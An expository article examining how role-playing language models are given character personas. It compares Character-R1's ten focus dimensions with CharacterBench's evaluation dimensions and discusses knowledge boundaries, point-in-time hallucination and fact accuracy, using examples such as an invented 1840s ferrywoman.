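# Controlling a Role-Playing Language Model's Persona Through Separate Focus Dimensions

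## How a language model is given a character

A role-playing language model is a large language model that converses as a particular character instead of as a general assistant. The character may be a historical figure, someone from a novel, or a person invented by a user. People use such characters for companionship, interactive fiction and video games. In their survey of the field, *From Persona to Personalization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort personas by origin into demographic types (such as "a mathematician"), established figures (such as Socrates), and individuals modeled from their own data. Character.AI, a large role-playing service, had over 20 million monthly active users in October 2024, and they mostly chatted with characters that other users had written, according to Lee and Joseph (2026) in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*.

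A character has limited knowledge, a way of talking, moods, a view of the world and subjects it will not discuss. Developers would like to set each of these dimensions separately, for instance to make a character gentler without making it forget its past. This requires a way to specify one dimension alone, a visible change in the dialogue, no change in the other dimensions, and a test that measures that dimension by itself. Whether a model can meet these conditions depends first on its input.

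### Profile, conversation and reply

A language model takes in text and produces text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words: from everything it has received so far it computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats until the reply is complete. To get a character out of it, a developer puts a description of the character in front of the conversation. This description is the character profile. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CharacterBench*, a large collection of tests for such characters, write the task as a formula that simplifies to

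reply = LLM(P, C + u)

where P is the profile, C is the dialogue so far, u is the user's new message, and the plus sign joins u to the end of C.

Suppose P reads: "Hester Pell, 61, runs a rope ferry in the 1840s. Blunt. Speaks in short sentences and never asks questions. The fare is twopence." In C, the user has asked about the river and Hester has answered that it is running high. The user then sends u: "Can I phone ahead tomorrow and book a place?" A fitting reply would be "Don't know what that means. Be at the landing by six." An ordinary assistant might instead offer to make the booking and ask for a preferred time. That reply would not fit the 1840s setting or Hester's blunt manner, and it would include a question, which P rules out.

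The model keeps no record of Hester between replies, so the chat program sends P and C again with every new message. Anything that drops out of them is no longer available to the model. SillyTavern's *Character Design*, the documentation of a program that connects characters to a model of the user's choice, describes what is sent and when. The name, description, personality and scenario go to the model with every request. The opening message is sent once, at the start of the chat, and sample dialogues drop out as the chat history fills the available space. With an older model that could take in 2,048 tokens, a 1,000-token profile cut the room for the chat roughly in half. Newer models have far more room, but a long enough conversation still fills it.

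### Who writes the profile

On services where users build the characters, the profile is a form with fields, and role-players often call the completed form a character card. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of Character.AI, list these text fields:

| Field | Content | Limit in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | The name the character uses in chat | 20 |
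| Tagline | A short line for people browsing the site | 50 |
| Description | A few sentences about the character | 500 |
| Greeting (required) | The character's opening message | 4,096 |
| Definition | Backstory, and instructions on how to talk and act | 32,000 |

Most creators leave the longer fields empty. In the sample that Lee and Joseph collected between July 2024 and January 2025, 33% of characters had a long description and only 4% had a definition. For a typical character on the site, P was a name, a greeting and perhaps a line or two more, and the model had to supply the rest. The descriptions that creators do write often go beyond a single character's traits. Kieserman and colleagues found cards that describe a whole family or classroom, and others that give the user a role, such as the character's maid or assistant.

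An experiment in the same study suggests that the fields are not separate controls. The researchers made 40 copies of one character and put its age in only one field of each copy: the tagline, the description, the greeting or the definition. Asked for its age, the character answered correctly 39 times and refused once, so text from all four fields reaches the model. They then made 50 more copies whose fields gave contradictory ages, such as 21 in one and 61 in another. No field won consistently, and as the number of contradictory ages grew, the character became more likely to state an age that appeared in none of the fields. The experiment tested only one fact on one service, but the results fit the formula, in which all the fields end up in the same P and a field's name does not guarantee its text any priority.

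Users are rarely a character's only authors, because companies that run language models also put a system prompt before the conversation. These standing instructions take precedence over what the user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a chain of authority in which the model's developer sets rules that nobody further down can override, the company deploying the model adds its own, and personas written by users come last. Most companies keep the upper layers secret, and they can be changed by editing text. In July 2025, xAI changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within a week, adding and removing lines about political incorrectness and vulgarity. On a role-play service that works this way, a character can change even if its author has not edited its card. Developers also use the upper layers to limit what any character may say, whatever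 that character's own morals.

### Prompting, training and judging

The formula leaves a developer two obvious things to work on, the text in P and the model itself.

Prompting gives a model a character by changing its input text. It needs no training and works immediately for a new character. It can also use what the model has already learned about famous people, so a profile of Einstein can be short. The drawbacks Chen and colleagues list are the tokens it uses and the limit on how much text the model can take in.

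In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect dialogues in which characters speak as they should, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it tends to produce similar lines. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Crab*, gathered 41,631 dialogues across 18,424 roles. They kept the number of dialogues per role low so that the model would learn to work from a profile instead of memorising particular people. Fine-tuning also reproduces faults in the data. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Dialogue*, point out that a scene often conflicts with the character's fixed profile. For example, a man described as cheerful may spend the whole scene in mourning. Training on such pairs reinforces departures from the profile.

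In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same message, each reply receives a score (the reward), and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward may come from a second model that has learned people's preferences, or from a fixed rule, such as whether a label matches the one in the data, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and programming well because answers there are right or wrong. The main difficulty in using them for role-play is that a reply like Hester's about the landing has no correct answer to check it against.

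Many recent models also write reasoning text before they reply. In *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes an internal monologue that identifies what to focus on in its next reply, then speaks as the character. Reasoning does not always help. Models trained to reason about code and mathematics tend to play roles worse when applied to the task directly, and Tang and colleagues give this as their reason for training with character-specific rewards. *Thinking in Character* (2025) scores the monologue itself on how closely it follows the character's settings and whether it leads to a reply that fits them.

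Researchers use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's replies, because human annotators are slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues trained their judge model, CharacterJudge, on replies that people had scored, and found that its scores matched people's more closely than GPT-4's did. The choice of judge matters, since ChatGPT often gave role-play dialogues higher marks than human annotators did in a study by He and colleagues.

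Persona-Chat, a 2018 dataset, gave models a few superficial facts to talk from, such as age and hobbies. Character-LLM (9 characters), ChatHaruhi (32) and RoleLLM (100) followed in 2023, each built around a fixed cast. CharacterEval, a Chinese test set with 77 characters, appeared in 2024. These projects relied largely on prompting and imitation. Researchers turned to reinforcement learning with reasoning text in 2025 and 2026. *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as a move from imitating a character's behaviour to simulating its thinking.

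### In character and out of character

A reply is in character when the profile allows it and makes it plausible. A ferrywoman of the 1840s who takes telephone bookings, for example, is out of character. Many replies contradict nothing in the profile but are bland. The scoring guide in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) puts these in the middle of a five-point scale, as broadly plausible but generic and only partly in character. *AdaMARP* (2026) and *EvolvingWorld* (2026), two frameworks for role-play in interactive stories, use the rule of thumb that a reader should still recognise who is speaking when the names are hidden. This rule works better for characters with a distinctive voice, such as a pirate, than for a bank clerk, whose lines can be in character even if almost anyone could have said them.

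Persona consistency is the agreement of a character's replies with its profile and with its own earlier replies. In the formula, these are agreement with P and agreement with C. CharacterBench tests the first as attribute and behaviour consistency and the second as memory consistency. The two can conflict. If Hester mistakenly says that the fare is threepence, her next answer about it can match her profile or her earlier reply, but not both.

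A model can score high on consistency with a profile that happens to describe what it would have done anyway. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had six models play out 40 stories from a point partway through the plot. At 3,846 decisions they removed the character's persona, leaving only a name, a location and factual memories, and had the model choose again. A judge model rated each choice on a five-step scale of forcefulness, from yielding to crossing a line by force, theft or deceit. In about three of every four decisions, the choice made without the persona was already within the range that the persona supported. The persona demonstrably changed the outcome in fewer than one in five. Yet in interviews during the stories, the characters scored between 87 and 96 out of 100, on average, for knowing who they were. The scale measures only forcefulness, so a profile might still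 transform a character's voice without changing its decisions. Separate control requires more than consistency, because the control setting has to change what the model does.

### Three things called a dimension

Writers on role-play use the word "dimension" for three things. The first is a field in the profile, written before the conversation begins, such as AdaMARP's field for speaking style. The second is a label that the model writes in its reasoning during the conversation to mark what matters for its next reply. Character-R1 has ten of these labels, called focus dimensions, including Style, Emotion and Safety. The model adds a short description to each one, called a focus attribute. The third is a test score that a person or a judge model assigns afterwards, such as AdaMARP's score for "Speaking Style Fidelity".

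Scores with similar names can measure different things, so two models that have both "improved in style" may have improved in different ways. Crab's "Role Language" score covers fitting actions as well as vocabulary and tone. CharacterBench has no style score because it counts a way of speaking as one behaviour among others. EvolvingWorld's style score includes whether the language sounds natural, which Character-R1 labels separately as Human_Like.

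In an example from Character-R1, the profile field, the label and the reply do not match within a single turn. Xiaoming is a 20-year-old who sells sweet potatoes in Ho Chi Minh City. Her profile describes her tone as calm and determined, with frequent ellipses and question marks. The user wonders why she has no time to travel if self-employed people can arrange their own hours. In its reasoning, the model writes the label Style with the attribute "Direct and honest", then replies, "I have to take care of my business, it's not that flexible."

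The attribute loosely paraphrases the tone and leaves out the punctuation. The reply has no ellipsis or question mark, although the dataset's reference reply has an ellipsis. Tang and colleagues count the answer as a success because it sounds calm and determined, which is a fair reading. "Often" also does not mean every time, so one reply is weak evidence about the model. But a developer who had edited the profile to get those ellipses would have seen the right label in the reasoning and no ellipses in the dialogue. EvolvingWorld lists tone and style markers as separate criteria under one style score. A judge could pass this reply's tone and fault its markers, and a reader could not tell from the single score which had failed.

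## The ten focus dimensions and where they come from

Character-R1's prompt includes definitions of all ten focus dimensions, and before each reply the model may name one or several of them. Tang and colleagues define them in roughly these terms:

| Focus dimension | What it covers | Examples in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The character's fixed identity: personality traits, history, achievements, relationships | "cheerful", "brave" |
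| Style | Manner of expression: tone, behaviour, way of speaking | "gentle", "clumsy", "tsundere" |
| Worldview | The setting, and the limits of what the character can know | 18th-century Europe |
| Emotion | What the character feels at the moment, which affects its tone | happy, angry, understanding |
| Empathetic | The character's stance towards the user, or its reaction to a situation | sarcasm, contempt, criticism, helplessness |
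| Engagement | Drawing the user in and encouraging them to continue | none |
| Human_Like | Natural wording in place of robotic or formal phrasing | none |
| Extension | New facts that the profile does not contain | career history, life events |
| Memory | Personal anecdotes, and recall of recent dialogue | "I love swimming" |
| Safety | Spotting sensitive topics and keeping the reply safe | politics, harm, illegal activities |

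"Tsundere" is a term from Japanese comics and animation for someone who acts cold or hostile but is affectionate underneath. CRPO, which Tang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the same labels.

### The link to CharacterBench

According to Tang and colleagues, the focus dimensions correspond to the dimensions that CharacterBench evaluates, so the benchmark's samples already come with labels. Zhou and colleagues chose the benchmark's dimensions by reviewing earlier studies and theories of how people interact, then reading 80 dialogues between people and language models. They settled on six aspects of a character, which they divided into 11 dimensions. Tang and colleagues do not list which focus dimension matches which benchmark dimension, so the matches in the last column below are inferred from the two sets of definitions.

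| Aspect | Dimension | What a good reply does | Type | Likely focus dimension (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Memory consistency | Agrees with facts and events from the conversation | Sparse | Memory |
| Knowledge | Fact accuracy | Gets facts about the character right | Sparse | Extension |
| Knowledge | Boundary consistency | Stays within what the character's world allows it to know | Sparse | Worldview |
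| Persona | Attribute consistency | Fits the identity and views in the profile | Sparse | Knowledge |
| Persona | Behaviour consistency | Fits the behaviour in the profile, including way of speaking | Sparse | Style |
| Emotion | Emotional self-regulation | Identifies and manages the character's own emotions | Sparse | Emotion |
| Emotion | Empathetic responsiveness | Recognises and soothes the user's emotions | Sparse | Empathetic |
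| Morality | Morality stability | Stays moral after toxic messages | Dense | Safety |
| Morality | Morality robustness | Stays moral even if the profile is immoral | Dense | Safety |
| Believability | Human-likeness | Sounds natural | Dense | Human_Like |
| Believability | Engagement | Holds the user's interest | Dense | Engagement |

CharacterBench's 11 dimensions become ten labels if both morality dimensions go under Safety. The topics in Safety's definition also appear among the nine categories of toxic message in the benchmark's morality tests. The match between Extension and fact accuracy is the least certain. To test fact accuracy, Zhou and colleagues give the model a short profile of a celebrity and ask about facts they have left out. This is close to adding details that the profile lacks, but an invented character's extra details have no true version to check against.

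If this mapping is right, "knowledge" means different things in the two schemes. The Knowledge label matches a persona score, while the benchmark's knowledge scores match Worldview and Extension.

Tables of CharacterBench results have 13 columns because Zhou and colleagues test attribute consistency and behaviour consistency in two ways each, labelled "bot" and "human". For attributes, a language model wrote the bot questions and people wrote the human ones. For behaviour, the bot version asks about something already in the profile. In the human version, the researchers replace the behaviour in the profile with one of 130 descriptions that they wrote themselves, then check whether the reply follows it. Character-R1 and CRPO both incorrectly describe the human columns as scores for a human persona or character, as when Tang and colleagues refer to a "simulated human character".

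### Sparse and dense dimensions

A sparse dimension shows only in some replies. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user remarks that a character must have sacrificed a lot, and the character answers that it was all worth it. The answer expresses one of the character's views but gives no evidence about its memory or the limits of its knowledge. Testing a sparse dimension requires a prompt that brings it up, such as asking a character from 17th-century England about computers to test the limits of its knowledge. A dense dimension, such as how natural the character sounds, shows in every reply.

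Two of the classifications are debatable. CharacterBench counts way of speaking as behaviour, which makes it sparse. That fits a catchphrase, but Hester Pell, the blunt ferrywoman, should use short sentences whenever she speaks. Morality is dense in the sense that every reply has to be acceptable, but a reply about ferry fares gives a judge little to assess. Zhou and colleagues wrote 900 toxic messages to draw out the characters' morality.

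The difference affects how easily a developer can tell whether a setting works. If Hester's author changes the fare from twopence to a penny, the conversation looks the same until a user asks the price, so the change could fail without anyone noticing. A change to how natural she sounds is noticeable at once, but it also affects every reply, including those where her memory or mood matters most, so it has more chances to cause interference.

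### Where the labels overlap

Knowledge, Extension and Memory can all cover the same fact. Suppose a user asks Hester whether she has any family. Her profile mentions none, so if she says she has a sister called Ann, the reply is an Extension. If the user asks for the sister's name an hour later, the fact comes under Memory. If Hester's author adds Ann to the profile, the fact becomes Knowledge. On this reading, the labels sort facts by where the model gets them.

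Models trained with the labels can misapply them. One of the test characters is Cake, a birthday cake that has turned into a poisonous villain. When a user asks what kind of cake she was originally, she answers that she was a fresh cream fruit cake. The model labels this answer Knowledge, and Character-R1 praises it for retrieving a precise detail of her backstory. By the definitions, the label should be Extension, because the profile says only that she was a celebrated product of a fine cake shop, and she has not mentioned her ingredients in the conversation. The detail does appear in the dataset's reference reply.

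CRPO includes an answer to the same question from another model trained with the Character-R1 method. That model puts the fruit cake under Memory, and its reasoning states that Cake mentioned it earlier, which she did not. A developer who saw only the Memory label would look for the source of the detail in the wrong place. The model also uses Extension for details about the original cake and Worldview for the cake shop.

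Personality traits are harder to assign to one dimension, since "cheerful" and "brave" are examples of Knowledge while "gentle" and "clumsy" are examples of Style. Perhaps Knowledge covers what is true of a character and Style covers how it comes across. Bravery would then need both. If a user asks Hester whether floods frighten her, her answer depends on a fact about her. If a child falls into the river, her bravery shows in what she does. A developer who wants to make Hester braver can't do so by setting a single label. The definition of Style also includes behaviour in general, which could cover almost anything a character does.

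The definitions of Style and Emotion both involve tone. These two are easier to tell apart, because a character's usual manner lasts longer than its mood. Hester, for example, can be blunt whether she is happy or angry. Human_Like is a third dimension that can cover wording. In Tang and colleagues' CRPO comparison, the Character-R1 model plays Xiaoming, the sweet-potato seller, who has to explain why she has no time to travel. The model's written plan includes ellipses under both Style and Human_Like, but the reply again contains none.

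Emotion and Empathetic can also be workably distinguished. Emotion is what the character feels, and Empathetic is how it treats the user. Someone grieving for her brother can still be kind to a stranger, so the two can vary separately. But anger at the user belongs to both, and the examples in the definitions blur the line further. "Understanding" is listed as an emotion, while "helplessness", which most people would call a feeling, is listed as a stance. In Character-R1's version of Xiaoming's reply, the model writes "Unwilling to explain" under Emotion and "Understanding and supportive" under Empathetic. Unwillingness is closer to an attitude towards the user than to an emotion, and her answer about having to look after her business is not especially supportive.

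The Empathetic label's definition also conflicts with the score likely used to test it. The definition allows contempt, but replies score higher on CharacterBench's measure of empathetic responsiveness when they recognise and soothe the user's feelings. Cake's profile describes her as taking great pleasure in suffering that she causes, so if she comforts an upset user, she may score well on empathy because she has gone out of character.

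Models also differ in how many dimensions they list as relevant. For Xiaoming's question about her free time, the model in Character-R1 lists six. The Character-R1 model in the CRPO comparison lists eight, and CRPO's own model lists only Memory, with the attribute that she has no holidays. All three produce a short reply about having to work. Different sets of labels can describe what a reply requires, and a longer list does not show that more dimensions shaped the dialogue.

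### Labels for the developer's aims

Engagement, Human_Like and Safety are qualities a developer wants in every character, not traits of a particular one. The definition of Human_Like refers to the speaker as "the assistant". An author can write one of these aims into a character, such as a barmaid who likes to keep people talking, but applying it to every character can conflict with some profiles. Hester never asks questions, yet asking one is an easy way to encourage a user to continue. A butler may need formal language. CharacterBench includes non-human characters such as tools and animals, and a robot that sounds robotic might be in character.

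Safety limits what content is allowed, and none of the ten labels is reserved for the character's own morals. Cake's cruelty therefore has to go under Knowledge, as a personality trait, or under Empathetic, as contempt for the user. CharacterBench doesn't separate content limits from a character's morals either. Its morality scores reward positive morality even when the profile describes someone immoral, so they don't measure whether a villain's values are convincing.

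Tang and colleagues looked for differences in how the model represents the focus dimensions. They made a two-dimensional plot of its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text, for 650 scenarios. The states for Safety, Emotion and Empathetic formed distinct clusters, while those for Knowledge and Style were spread evenly. The researchers describe the clustered dimensions as functional and the others as specific to the character. The clusters are some evidence that the model handles certain labels differently, but they could also result from differences in topic alone, such as between scenarios about crime and scenarios about grief. They also do not match the division between a character's traits and a developer's aims, since Emotion and Empathetic are part of who a character is.

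### A schema for writing profiles

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* divides a character into fields instead of labels. The researchers wanted a standard format for profiles so that they could compare characters fairly. They drew on personality psychology and on 50 popular profiles that users had written for Risu AI, a role-play program, and chose fields that a character could express in dialogue. The first version of their schema had 38 fields. The later version has 28, in five groups:

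| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Personal attributes | Name, age, gender, origin, appearance |
| Personality traits | Extraversion, conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism, openness; likes, dislikes; positive traits, negative traits |
| Relationships | Behaviour in normal situations, in close relationships and in conflict; friendly, hostile and neutral relationships |
| Motivations | Goal, morality, worldview |
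| Abilities | Skills, education; common emotions, ability to regulate them, way of expressing them |

An author can use this schema to make Hester patient with her family and harsh with strangers, or to give her a goal and a moral code. In the ten-label scheme, most of that would fall under the Knowledge label. An author can also specify separately what a character tends to feel, how well she controls it, and how she shows it, whereas Character-R1 has a single Emotion label for the present moment.

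The ten labels can express things that no profile field can, because an author fills in the schema before the conversation starts. The schema cannot record Hester's mood after an argument with a user, what she said five minutes ago, or a sister she has just mentioned for the first time. It also leaves out the developer's aims. Both sets of categories include "worldview", which in the schema is a brief account of the character's world, grouped with goals and morals. In Character-R1, it also defines what the character cannot know.

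Speech is the schema's most surprising omission. The first version had a field for it, but the later version dropped it, along with habits, occupation and background. None of the 28 fields is an obvious place for Hester's author to write that she speaks in short sentences. Such details can end up in other fields. In the profile of James Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy, the field for regulating emotions includes the way he moves his head from side to side. His goal includes eliminating his intellectual equal, which also describes a hostile relationship.

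The researchers checked whether the fields overlap. They converted the text of every field into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and plotted the results. The fields clustered by group, and the researchers concluded that the content does not overlap. The plot shows that an account of someone's goals generally reads differently from an account of their education, but not that an author could rewrite one field without contradicting another. If Moriarty's goal changed to a quiet retirement, the new text would still resemble other goals, but it would clash with much of his profile.

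Adding more fields also does not guarantee more control. The first five personality traits in the schema are the "Big Five" of personality psychology. Zhou and colleagues left these out of CharacterBench because testing them requires a very full profile and a standardised test. An author can specify how extraverted Hester is, but CharacterBench has no score to show whether the setting worked.

### Four premises of separate control

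The requirements for separate control amount to four premises. Take an author who wants to make Hester gentle instead of blunt:

1. The author can specify the dimension alone. "Gentle" can replace "blunt" in the profile without making the rest of it contradictory.
2. The setting changes its own part of the dialogue. Hester actually speaks more gently.
3. The setting leaves the other dimensions alone. The fare is still twopence, and she still does not know what a telephone is.
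4. A test can measure the dimension alone. A score for gentleness does not rise merely because her replies have become longer or more cheerful.

To state the second and third premises compactly, let sᵢ be the setting of dimension i and mᵢ a measurement of how that dimension appears in the dialogue. If a developer changes sᵢ and keeps every other setting fixed, mᵢ should move in the intended direction, and mⱼ should stay about the same for every other dimension j. With ten dimensions, there are ten intended effects and 90 possible side effects to check.

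How far the first premise holds depends on the dimension. Moving Hester to the 1990s changes her Worldview, but it also makes her fare absurd and her ignorance of telephones implausible. Her author would presumably want those to change too, so they don't count as unwanted changes, or interference. Someone has to decide which consequences are wanted before a test can count the others as faults. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* describes a milder case, in which researchers swapped the personal attributes of similar characters and kept the rest of each profile. Scores in single-question interviews fell by at most 0.18 on a five-point scale, and the researchers suspect that the new identities conflicted with the old text. The small average fall suggests that models can tolerate such conflicts, though an individual profile might still make no sense.

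CharacterBench's human test of behaviour consistency comes close to testing the second premise, since it adds a new behaviour to the profile and checks for it in the reply. It does not test the third, because the benchmark scores each sample only on the dimension it was built for. A reply could adopt the new behaviour, contradict something the character said earlier, and still get full marks.

A measurement error can also look like a failure of control. Suppose Hester's author makes her speech more formal and a judge model rates formal speech as unnatural. Her human-likeness score falls, and a researcher records interference between Style and Human_Like, even if ferry passengers of the 1840s would have found her speech normal. Prompting the judge to apply the definition of Human_Like more carefully would not settle whether the interference is real, because the definition itself discourages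 formal language.

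## What the character knows, believes and remembers

Knowledge covers facts from the profile, Memory covers facts from the conversation, and Extension covers facts the model invents. Worldview covers facts from the character's era and world. Hester Pell's ferry gives an example of each.

| Source of the fact | Focus dimension | What a reply may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profile | Knowledge | Give the fare as twopence | Change the fare |
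| The character's era and world | Worldview | Mention coaches and candles | Show any knowledge of telephones |
| The conversation | Memory | Repeat that the river is running high | "Recall" something nobody mentioned |
| Consistent invention | Extension | Give Hester a sister called Ann | Give her a sister who works at a telephone exchange |

Worldview covers beliefs as well as knowledge, and the beliefs can be false. If a user asks Hester what causes cholera, she should probably blame bad air, as most people did in the 1840s, because the correct answer, bacteria, would be out of character.

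An author can't specify extension independently of the other three. In CRPO, Tang and colleagues define it as adding facts that are "consistent but previously undefined". An invented fact has to be consistent with the profile, the era and everything said so far, so a change to any of these changes what the model may invent.

The sources can also disagree. CharacterBench includes Lü Xiaobu, a warrior of China's Three Kingdoms period, whose profile gives him a foster father called Yan but later describes him as the adopted son of a general, Ma Chao. In the conversation, he has already mentioned Yan as his foster father. When the user asks whether he is also Ma Chao's adopted son, he agrees, then calls Ma Chao his foster brother. Annotators gave this the lowest mark for contradicting the profile, although calling Ma Chao a brother is consistent with Yan being his only foster father.

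The model's training is a fifth source, which none of the ten labels covers. Hester's profile does not describe coaches or candles, so the model has to supply them from what it has learned about the period. It has also learned about later inventions such as telephones. Worldview therefore works as a filter on training, and the model should use only what a ferrywoman of the 1840s would know.

Models handle some of these sources much better than others. In CharacterBench, human raters gave the lowest score to 13% of seven models' answers to model-written questions about the profile and 23% of their answers about the conversation. They gave it to 39% of answers about the limits of the character's world and 42% of answers about facts that the researchers had left out of the profile. These figures are only a rough guide, because the questions were meant to provoke errors and the scoring scales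 differ. Still, the models did better on the two kinds of question whose answers are in the text they receive than on the two that depend on what they learned in training.

### The limits of the character's world

To test those limits, Zhou and colleagues write a question around a detail from a character's profile. In their main example, the profile places the character in 17th-century England, and the user asks whether the character is familiar with computers. The reply begins "Of course, computers". This is a boundary error, because the character claims knowledge that nobody in its world could have. The reply would fail even if it perfectly matched the character's manner.

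A refusal avoids the error but doesn't make a good reply. The benchmark's marking guide for boundary consistency has three levels:

1. The reply crosses the character's limits.
2. The reply stays within them, but avoids the question or shows nothing of the limits.
3. The reply stays within them and reflects them, including the character's background where that is relevant.

The reply "I can't answer that" belongs at the second level. A better answer would sound like a 17th-century person trying to make sense of an odd question. English speakers of the time already used "computer" for a person who does calculations, so the character might say, "I know a man who computes for the almanacs. Is it he you want?" A judge that checked only for the modern word might wrongly mark this as an error.

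Another of the benchmark's examples shows how strict this standard is. Dayu is an official who manages floods under the Xia, traditionally China's first dynasty. A user asks whether he designs dikes with computer graphics. He replies that there were no such devices as computers in his era, and describes the wooden rods and ropes he used instead. Annotators gave this answer the lowest mark because Dayu should not know that a computer is a device, though many readers would call it a good answer, since it is historically sensible and tells the user something about his work. His denial shows the same forbidden knowledge as the 17th-century character's "Of course." The phrase "in my era" also shows knowledge he shouldn't have, because it describes his own time from outside.

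The limits can come from a character's education instead of the century it lives in. Wang is a present-day student whose profile says he has taken hardly any history courses. When asked whether teaching at the Tang dynasty's imperial academy resembled teaching at a modern school, he says he isn't sure because he didn't study history, then guesses that it was different because the technology was different. This reply earned the top mark. Both the admission and the vague guess are what such a student might say.

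In these tests, 133 of GPT-4's 209 replies received the lowest mark, compared with 77 of 226 for Claude 3 Opus. One plausible reason is that developers train general assistants to answer questions, while a boundary test requires the model to withhold an answer it has. Later models are not clearly better than Claude 3 Opus. Tang and colleagues report boundary scores of 4.40 out of 5 for Claude 4 Opus and 4.10 for Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, while Claude 3 Opus scored 4.45 in English in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

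Small differences between such scores mean little, because boundary errors are hard to mark automatically. In English, CharacterJudge's marks correlated with people's marks at 0.88 for fact accuracy but only 0.65 for boundary consistency. GPT-4o's correlation on boundaries was 0.35, or 0.53 when Zhou and colleagues also showed it the detail that the question was meant to test. Dayu's answer suggests that boundary errors are hard to mark because a judge has to notice what a denial presupposes.

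### A character fixed at one point in a story

A character's knowledge can also stop partway through their own life. Suppose an author sets Sherlock Holmes in 1890, a year before his struggle with Moriarty at the Reichenbach Falls, after which the world believes he is dead. If a user asks how he survived the falls, Holmes shouldn't know what the user means. He shouldn't describe his escape, even if the description matches the books, because it hasn't happened by 1890. Replying "That hasn't happened yet" would repeat Dayu's mistake, since only someone who knew about the struggle could say so. A fitting reply would be "I have no business in Switzerland at present. Who told you otherwise?"

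Researchers call this error point-in-time character hallucination. Character hallucination is the broader term for a character stating things that its profile, world or story does not support. In 2024, Ahn, Lee and colleagues built TimeChara, a benchmark for the point-in-time version.

Placing a character at a point in a story limits what they know more precisely than placing them in a century. Hester can never know about telephones, but Holmes learns what happens at the Reichenbach Falls in 1891, so he shouldn't know about it in 1890. The model has to put the events of the plot in order and find the character's place among them. It can mistakenly include events that haven't happened yet, or leave out ones the character should remember, such as how Holmes met Watson.

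Editing the profile solves the problem only for invented characters. Suppose Hester's author has planned that a bridge will put her ferry out of business in 1851. If the author leaves this out of the profile, the model has no information about it. But leaving the Reichenbach Falls out of Holmes's profile does not remove what the model learned about them in training. The author could add an instruction that Holmes knows nothing about the falls, but then the falls would be in the text the model uses to write every reply. The author can specify the date on its own, as separate control requires, but must then rely on the model to work out everything that follows from it.

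### Invention and accuracy

A profile leaves out almost everything about a person, so a character that never invented anything could hardly hold a conversation. If a user asks Hester about her family, the model can invent any answer that fits. But Einstein had a younger sister, Maja, so if the model playing him invents a brother instead, the answer is plausible but false. An instruction to fill in whatever the profile leaves out therefore improves Hester but makes Einstein unreliable.

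CharacterBench's test of fact accuracy shows this conflict. It covers 105 celebrities, whose profiles Zhou and colleagues expanded and corrected using Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. The answers are in a detailed profile that the model never sees. A complete and correct answer gets four points and a wrong answer gets one. A reply gets two points if it avoids the question, or if its answer contradicts nothing but does not appear in the detailed profile. A consistent but previously undefined fact, which is what Extension requires, therefore gets the same score as avoiding the question.

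The scale also makes guessing worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the model's guess is completely correct, and assume that any other guess is wrong. The expected mark for guessing is

4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

while declining to answer earns 2. Guessing is better whenever p is above one third. A developer who used this mark as a training reward would encourage a model to state facts about real people that it gets wrong more than half the time.

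Fact accuracy is low for nearly every model. In the CRPO results, Gemini 3 Pro scores 2.91 out of 5 and Claude 4 Opus 2.44, far below their boundary scores. Most of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested were less accurate in English than in Chinese. Qwen2-72B, for example, scored 3.00 in Chinese and 2.59 in English. The questions are based on a Chinese encyclopedia, so the models' training data may include more about these people in Chinese.

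Training on role-play does little to improve fact accuracy. When Tang and colleagues applied CRPO to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, its memory consistency rose from 3.59 to 4.53, but its fact accuracy rose only from 2.40 to 2.58. Training the model to imitate example dialogues raised memory consistency to 4.03 and lowered fact accuracy to 2.22. This makes sense because practice can teach a model to make better use of a conversation it can see, but cannot help it recall facts about a celebrity that it never learned.

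A judge can mistake a dull answer for a false one when a character is invented, because there is often no true answer to check against. In the Character-R1 study, Tang and colleagues criticise other models for generic answers, such as "vanilla cake", about what Cake, the poisonous birthday cake, used to be. "Vanilla cake" is less vivid than their own model's "fresh cream fruit cake", but Cake's profile names no ingredients, so the answer does not contradict it. The criticism is fair on style, but it does not show that the other models hallucinated.

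Allowing Extension for invented characters but forbidding it for real ones would make historical figures dull, because nobody recorded most of what they did. An Einstein who describes his breakfast is better to talk to than one who refuses, and no biography is likely to contradict him. But to invent safely, the model has to distinguish details that nobody recorded, such as that breakfast, from recorded facts missing from its training data. If the data never mentioned Einstein's sister Maja, the model may not be able to tell that she is a missing fact rather than a detail it can invent.

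### Characters that the model already knows

For famous characters, a model's training can fill in much of what a profile leaves out. It can also supply things the character should not say, such as Holmes's later adventures, so it is unclear in advance whether fame helps or hurts.

*Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 famous characters with 102 invented ones. The researchers later revised the study as *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, the source of the profile schema with five groups of fields. The famous characters came from 34 films, series and animations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed fan-written wiki pages about them into profiles. For the invented characters, the researchers combined traits at random, kept the combinations that a model judged coherent, and had another model write stories about the resulting characters.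 Claude then condensed the stories into profiles with the same fields. The comparison is unusually fair because both groups had detailed profiles in one format, so the main difference was whether the character could have appeared in the model's training data.

The profiles were fairly accurate. They contained 153 facts on average, and an automatic check found support for 141 of them in the source material. If the character is famous, the other 12 might contradict what the model has learned about them. Wiki pages also tend to cover a character's whole story, so a profile made from one does not place the character at a particular point in that story.

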